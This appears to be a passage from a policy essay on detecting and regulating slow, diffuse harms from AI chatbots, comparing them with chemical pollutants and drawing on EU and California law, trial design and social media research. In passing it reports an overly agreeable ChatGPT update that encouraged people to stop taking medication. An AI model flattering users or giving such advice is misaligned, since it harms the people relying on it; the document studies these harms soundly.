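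The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). After an evaluation, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if it has "serious and substantiated concern", a lower standard than proof that the model caused harm.

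Enforcement of the EU AI Act has just begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act could catch a diffuse harm if a provider or the Commission looked for one, but it doesn't require anyone to monitor a population for years. The EU has also postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, until December 2027.

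Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more useful for finding slow harms. It lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. Researchers could request data on what a video feed showed different groups of users and compare it with the results of a health survey.

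The data wouldn't cover people who don't use the platform, and someone would have to suspect a harm before requesting the data. Article 40 could still help researchers detect a diffuse harm from feeds, but it applies to a chatbot only once the Commission has designated the service, however many users it has. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports could reveal a sudden change at one company but are unlikely to catch a diffuse harm, because referral counts are as hard to interpret as other incident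 counts, and someone who is gradually losing touch with friends may never trigger a referral. The law also lets people sue, but only if a violation has injured them, so Smuha's doubts about relying on individual lawsuits apply here too.

### Responses short of a ban

Regulators often have options between doing nothing and banning a product. In the 1970s, American officials considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner describe how, in 1978, the Department of Agriculture instead required less nitrite and an additive that blocks the carcinogens from forming. Inspectors tested bacon and let plants correct their methods. Within a year after testing began, nearly all bacon had no detectable carcinogens of this kind.

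The swine flu campaign of 1976 shows what can happen when officials neglect a middle option. A member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the campaign caused some deaths. Storing the vaccine would also have been risky, since an epidemic might have spread faster than doctors could distribute the doses.

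An AI company could start with closer study, then warn users, change a default setting, alter the model and finally withdraw it. The table extends the chatbot example, assuming that the damage stops when people stop using the feature. The feature is worth $20 million a year, and the figures cover five years.

| Response | Benefits lost | Damage avoided if the feature is harmful | Best choice if the probability of harm is |
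|---|---|---|---|
| Study only | none | none | below 2% |
| Warn users | $2 million | $100 million | 2% to 6% |
| Off unless the user turns it on | $32 million | $600 million | 6% to 17% |
| Off for everyone | $100 million | $1 billion | above 17% |

Changing the default sacrifices relatively little of the feature's benefit because the people who value it most can turn it back on. With this option, the company should switch memory off for everyone only above 17%, compared with 10% when the only alternative was to do nothing. The calculation would change if the people most at risk were also the most likely to turn the feature back on.

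Withdrawing a model can also do harm, as users' grief over losing GPT-4o showed. A company could reduce this harm by announcing the date early and letting people move to another model gradually. It may have to act faster if a model is encouraging people to stop taking their medication, as ChatGPT did after the April 2025 update.

Šucha's three-year pilot, which would compare groups with different levels of AI exposure, begins a longer plan for governments. In the second year, developers would start testing assessments of cumulative effects. From the third year, national surveys would adopt the measures that worked, and a general review would follow after year five. Šucha accepts that if the pilot finds nothing, the case for strict regulation becomes weaker.

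How much weaker depends on the study's statistical power. Suppose experts put the probability of harm at 10% beforehand, and the study has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it has 80% power and finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

In the chatbot example, the company could then turn memory back on by default and only warn users. If the study has 20% power, the same result lowers the probability only to 8.6%, and the feature should stay off by default. A positive result from the stronger study would raise the probability to 64%, enough to switch the feature off for everyone. The 64% holds only if the study has ruled out other explanations, such as lonely people being more likely to use chatbots.

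Šucha also suggests automatic reviews when a system's effects approach a set limit, but doesn't say what the limits should be. Regulators should publish the limits before the first results arrive, along with the statistical power of the planned study. Otherwise a company could present a weak study as proof of safety, and a regulator could keep restrictions in place whatever the study found.

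## Where the chemical analogy breaks down

Regulators can set a limit for lead in blood because a microgram of lead is the same in every child. AI has no unit of exposure that is similarly uniform, and its effects differ from those of a pollutant in several other ways. Some of these differences make a method unusable, others only make it more expensive, and a few make AI easier to study than a chemical.

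### No conserved substance

Chemists can track how much of a pollutant enters and leaves an environment. Suppose factories release 100 kilograms of a substance into a lake each year, and a fifth of the amount in the lake breaks down or flows out each year. The amount should settle at 500 kilograms. If it has settled at 800, 160 kilograms must be entering each year, and inspectors can look for the source of the other 60.

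Nobody can do this for loneliness or trust. Loneliness has many causes and no fixed total, so if it rises in a town by more than chatbot use would predict, the excess doesn't point to hidden chatbot use. An effect can also grow without new exposure. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot can pass it on to ten friends and still hold it. A fish, by contrast, can only accumulate DDT that already exists.

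The accumulation tests are the hardest to apply to AI, because there are no concentrations from which to calculate a bioconcentration factor. Persistence tests are easier to apply, since researchers can estimate a half-life by measuring the same outcome repeatedly. Noise is an encouraging precedent, because researchers have linked years of traffic noise to heart disease even though noise leaves no residue in the body.

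But noise has a unit, the decibel, whereas researchers have to construct a unit for each AI trait, such as the steering-vector strength in the Kirk trials. A strength of 0.5 could mean something different in another model, so people would have to rate both models on a common scale to compare the two. Researchers can therefore still run dose-response studies of a single trait, but a general limit on "AI exposure" would be meaningless.

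### Models that change during the study

A molecule of PFOS made in 1950 is identical to one made today, but GPT-4o changed within two years. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was in regular use in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default model. During that time OpenAI released and withdrew the overly agreeable April 2025 update. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. As of August 2026, the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI had given developers dated from November 2024, so researchers couldn't rerun tests on the later versions people used in 2025.

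If a study takes longer than a model version stays in use, its results will describe a version that has already been replaced or retired. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results for GPT-4 may not hold for GPT-4o, even on similar tasks. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* concedes that models keep proliferating and that minor changes can affect their safety. This makes read-across (using data on one to infer the safety of another) riskier from one model to the next than between related chemicals.

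However, some aspects of a product change faster than others. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI science tutor for English schools and called it a "moving intervention". The underlying model and the interface can change quickly. Functions such as feedback on answers change more slowly, and the aim of getting pupils to recall facts and correct their mistakes may hardly change at all. A finding about feedback could therefore still hold after the model is replaced.

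Harrison and colleagues propose running many short randomised trials, one after another, as the product changes. With 400 people in each group, one trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Six such trials, each on a new version, could together detect an effect of 0.08 if it were the same for every version. If the true effects varied between versions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest reliably detectable average effect would be about 0.14. But six four-week trials with new participants each time would miss a harm that takes six months to appear.

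Some online platforms take another approach, keeping a random group of users on an old version for months or longer while the other group gets each new change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, drawing on the experience of 26 experts from platforms and universities. The difference between the groups reflects a "sequence of interventions". This comparison can show whether two years of updates did harm overall, which is what matters for a population, but not which update to reverse.

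Some problems also persist from one model to the next. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analysed health conversations donated by users in four countries and labelled with the model that answered. The risk did not decline across three years of model versions, although the study couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it.

In the same study, a quarter of the conversations that had passed a fixed checklist were rated high-risk once the analysis considered what users had disclosed about themselves. The same advice about exercise can be fine for one person and dangerous for another, so replies can't be counted as equal doses.

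A trial at Google DeepMind gives some reason to think that researchers can still measure average effects. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model had access to their earlier conversations, a profile from a survey, or neither. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close people found the model, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The team planned the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Everyone used the model, so there was no unexposed group to compare the changes over the week with.

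The measuring instrument can change as well. Hospitals and companies increasingly use one AI model to judge another's output, and a developer may update the judge too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. If its scores on those cases shift, the judge has changed. Clinicians also need to review new cases, because a judge that still scores the old ones correctly may fail on a new kind of patient.

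Researchers can therefore still monitor models that change, provided they record the version and repeat their tests. But a regulator can't establish a safe dose once and rely on it for decades, as it might for a chemical.

### Benefits at low doses

People use AI because it helps them. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that the comparison with pollution "risks pathologizing AI use" and suggests that moderate use could be beneficial and extreme use harmful. The invented figures below show how this pattern would affect a study of loneliness.

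| Chatbot use per day | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 hour | −1 point |
| 2 hours | 0 |
| 3 hours | +3 points |

A straight line between zero and three hours would predict that one hour of use makes people 1 point lonelier, but it actually makes them 1 point less lonely. A trial comparing two hours with none would find no effect. If a regulator cut everyone's use by an hour, people at two or three hours would become less lonely, but those at one hour would become lonelier.

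Real benefits of AI systems are easy to find. In Harrison and colleagues' trial, pupils with the AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised in their own way (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). This result is preliminary because 31% of the pupils missed the final test, and more of those pupils came from the control group. For companion chatbots, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that the link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among more intensive users. This would fit companionship use becoming harmful at high doses, but the link could also arise because unhappy people use companions more.

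One person can also benefit and suffer at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study that identified "satisfied dependents", users of AI companions who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. A monitoring programme that tracked only loneliness would count them as successes.

Some nutrients have curves of this shape. Too little vitamin A can cause blindness and too much can damage the liver, so nutritionists set both a recommended intake and an upper limit. AI researchers can likewise test several doses, including none and a moderate one. The Kirk trials, in which some effects peaked at a moderate strength, show that this is practical. Researchers can therefore still use dose-response testing, but they can't assume a straight line by default. The argument for acting on persistence alone is also weaker, because a lasting effect may be a benefit,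 such as a skill learned from a tutor.

### People who choose and react

Šucha accepts that using technology involves conscious agency, unlike passive contamination. A person can judge a chatbot unreliable and ignore its advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

This difference is smaller for ambient exposure. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* reports that almost 65% of Americans don't recognise when they are using AI, and people can't weigh an influence they don't know about. People also choose exposures other than AI, such as smoking, and epidemiologists still established that smoking causes lung cancer.

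A harder problem arises when people react to the research itself. Oster (2019), in *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors*, found that before 1993, nurses who took vitamin E were about 10% less likely to die within two years than those who didn't. Two prominent studies in 1993 suggested that it protected the heart, and the gap grew to 25%. After a 2004 analysis of randomised trials suggested that it might increase deaths, the gap fell back to about 10%.

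The people taking the vitamin had changed, though the vitamin itself presumably had not. In a separate national survey, vitamin E users were 0.7 percentage points less likely to smoke than other people before experts favoured the vitamin, 4 points less likely while they did, and 1.6 points afterwards. Adjusting for smoking, diseases and other measured differences hardly altered the pattern.

The same thing could happen with chatbots even if they had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 20 of 100 users and 20 of 100 non-users are lonely. A newspaper then reports that chatbots cause loneliness, and half of the users who aren't lonely stop using chatbots. Now 20 of the remaining 60 users are lonely, or 33%, compared with 20 of 140 non-users, or 14%. A new survey would show a gap of 19 points and seem to confirm the report.

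People may respond quickly when a word becomes known as a sign of AI use. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and similar words began to appear less often in research abstracts around April 2024, soon after researchers had identified them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which is less well known as a sign of it, kept becoming more common. Another team attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta point out that it began before then.

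*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same words in papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 in the same years. Someone who monitored only "delve" would have concluded that AI-assisted writing had disappeared. The word may have declined because newer models use it less, but the decline would mislead a monitoring programme whatever the cause. Holzwarth and colleagues add that some writers avoid words that AI models use often while others pick them up, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger.

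Randomised trials largely avoid the vitamin E problem because researchers, not participants, decide who gets the AI. Organisers of long-running surveys don't have that control, so they should record when major findings reach the news and check whether the mix of users changes afterwards. They could also keep some word lists and test questions secret for a few years, as exam boards do, and deposit copies with an independent body so that nobody can alter them later. Even with these precautions, a gap that opens between users and non-users after heavy publicity is weak evidence of harm.

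### Changes that may not be harms

Broken eggs were clearly bad for falcons, but it is less clear whether AI's effects on writing are good or bad. Kosch and colleagues compared CHI papers from 2021–2023 with those from 2024–2026. Vocabulary became about 19% more varied, contrary to the common fear that AI makes all writing alike. But the papers also became harder to read, with the average reading-ease score falling from 29.4 to 22.3. Readers might regret the denser style even if authors value it. Words had also begun to get longer before any CHI author could have used ChatGPT, so it can't have started that trend.

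*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models significantly alter the meaning of people's writing, and it calls this a distortion. That word fits if a writer wanted to keep the original meaning and didn't notice the change, but not if the writer read the new version and preferred it. We can't tell these cases apart by counting altered sentences.

Whether remembering less counts as an injury also depends on what people forget. Most people now remember few phone numbers, and hardly anyone calls that an injury. It is more serious if a nurse can't recall a common dose when the computers are down.

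Toxicologists have argued over endpoints too, for instance over whether an enlarged liver in a rat is damage or a harmless adaptation. They could often settle such arguments by checking whether the animal later fell ill. More data may not settle disagreements about AI's effects, because people can agree on what has changed and still disagree about whether it is bad.

Researchers can reduce the problem by describing a change neutrally and letting others judge whether it is harmful. They could ask people before a study which abilities they would mind losing, then test those. There is little debate that missed tumours, suicide attempts and lost jobs are harms. Monitoring can also show that people's writing style has changed or their sense of identity has narrowed, but calling AI a "contaminant" assumes that such changes are harmful.

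### Output that is partly speech

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* concedes that restricting generative AI raises concerns about free expression that don't arise with industrial chemicals such as PFOS. For example, a rule against chatbots that make people more hostile to immigration would require officials to decide which political arguments a chatbot may present. People also have an interest in receiving information, whether or not chatbots have any rights.

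American courts haven't decided how far free-speech protection extends to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used it. The parties settled in January 2026, before the courts made a final ruling on the question.

This difference barely weakens the methods for detecting harm, because measuring an effect doesn't stop anyone from speaking. It mainly limits what regulators can do afterwards. They can more safely regulate design features such as memory, default settings and break reminders, which apply whatever the conversation is about. But some harms come from the content itself, and a government may have to leave a few of those unregulated even when the evidence is good.

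### Where AI is easier to study

Toxicologists can't ethically expose a random half of a city's children to lead, but technology companies already run randomised experiments on very large numbers of people. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 such experiments a year, typically lasting from three days to three months.

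An AI company could give each of two versions of a chatbot to 10 million users. If one user in a hundred answered a survey about loneliness, the company would have 100,000 answers per group and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations, assuming the versions don't affect who answers. Because both groups would have a chatbot, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of having one, but it could show whether a feature such as memory does harm.

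Short experiments may also predict longer ones better than sceptics expect. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes direction over time. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But some effects do reverse. Facebook removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, from a random group's feeds, and these people were more active than other users after one month but less active after two years.

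The Netflix results are only limited reassurance, because two months is still short and platforms mostly measure activity, not well-being. Few companies run long experiments, and they often stop those with very large effects early, so reversals may be more common than they appear in the experiments that continue.

AI companies also keep detailed logs, whereas nobody recorded each time a child swallowed lead dust. The companies control those logs, but researchers can use donated conversations instead. Models with public weights are harder to monitor. Stein and colleagues note that people can run them on their own hardware, so the usage data is scattered among many small hosts.

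A company can also change a hosted model in a day, while lead pipes can stay in the ground for a century. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update shows how useful this speed is. But users may not accept a fast remedy, as *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents for GPT-4o.

### Drugs, diets and social media as alternatives

Drug regulators account for benefits much better than chemical regulators do. They expect a medicine to help, weigh that benefit against its side effects, and keep monitoring the medicine after approval. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts this approach to AI and proposes separate baselines for different age groups. A jump in session length might reflect healthy interest among adults but growing dependency among adolescents, and a combined average could hide the difference.

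The proposal would escalate findings by severity instead of by the number of incidents. That works for a harm like a chatbot encouraging self-harm, but it could miss a diffuse one. Drug monitoring is also poorly suited to models that change. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns that a drug usually has a stable composition while an AI system may not, but accepts that researchers can still evaluate an AI system's effects.

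Nutrition research is a better guide to exposures that people choose, combine and sometimes need. Parikh and colleagues compare current AI experiments to studying diet by serving a single meal in a laboratory. One meal can reveal a mechanism, but not the effect of eating that way for years. Nutritionists follow people's habits over long periods, and AI researchers will have to do the same. They should also expect the weakness that the vitamin E episode exposed in nutrition research.

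Social media research has the most in common with AI research. Feeds change constantly, one person's use affects others, much of the content is speech, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Its record is discouraging, because the dispute over social media's effect on teenagers' mental health remains unresolved. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should correct the consistent shortcomings of that work before a wave of studies on AI and children arrives.

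Some of the proposed corrections come from environmental science. According to the University of Cambridge, a 2025 paper by Orben and Matias proposes public registries of digital harms, similar to the schemes through which residents report polluted waterways. Just Security prefers a comparison with plastics, but this adds less because it shares most of the chemical analogy's weaknesses.

Drug monitoring is probably the best starting point for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the benefits are clear and the worst errors are recognisable. For everyday use over many years, nutrition and social media research fit better, but neither field has a good substitute for the specimen bank.
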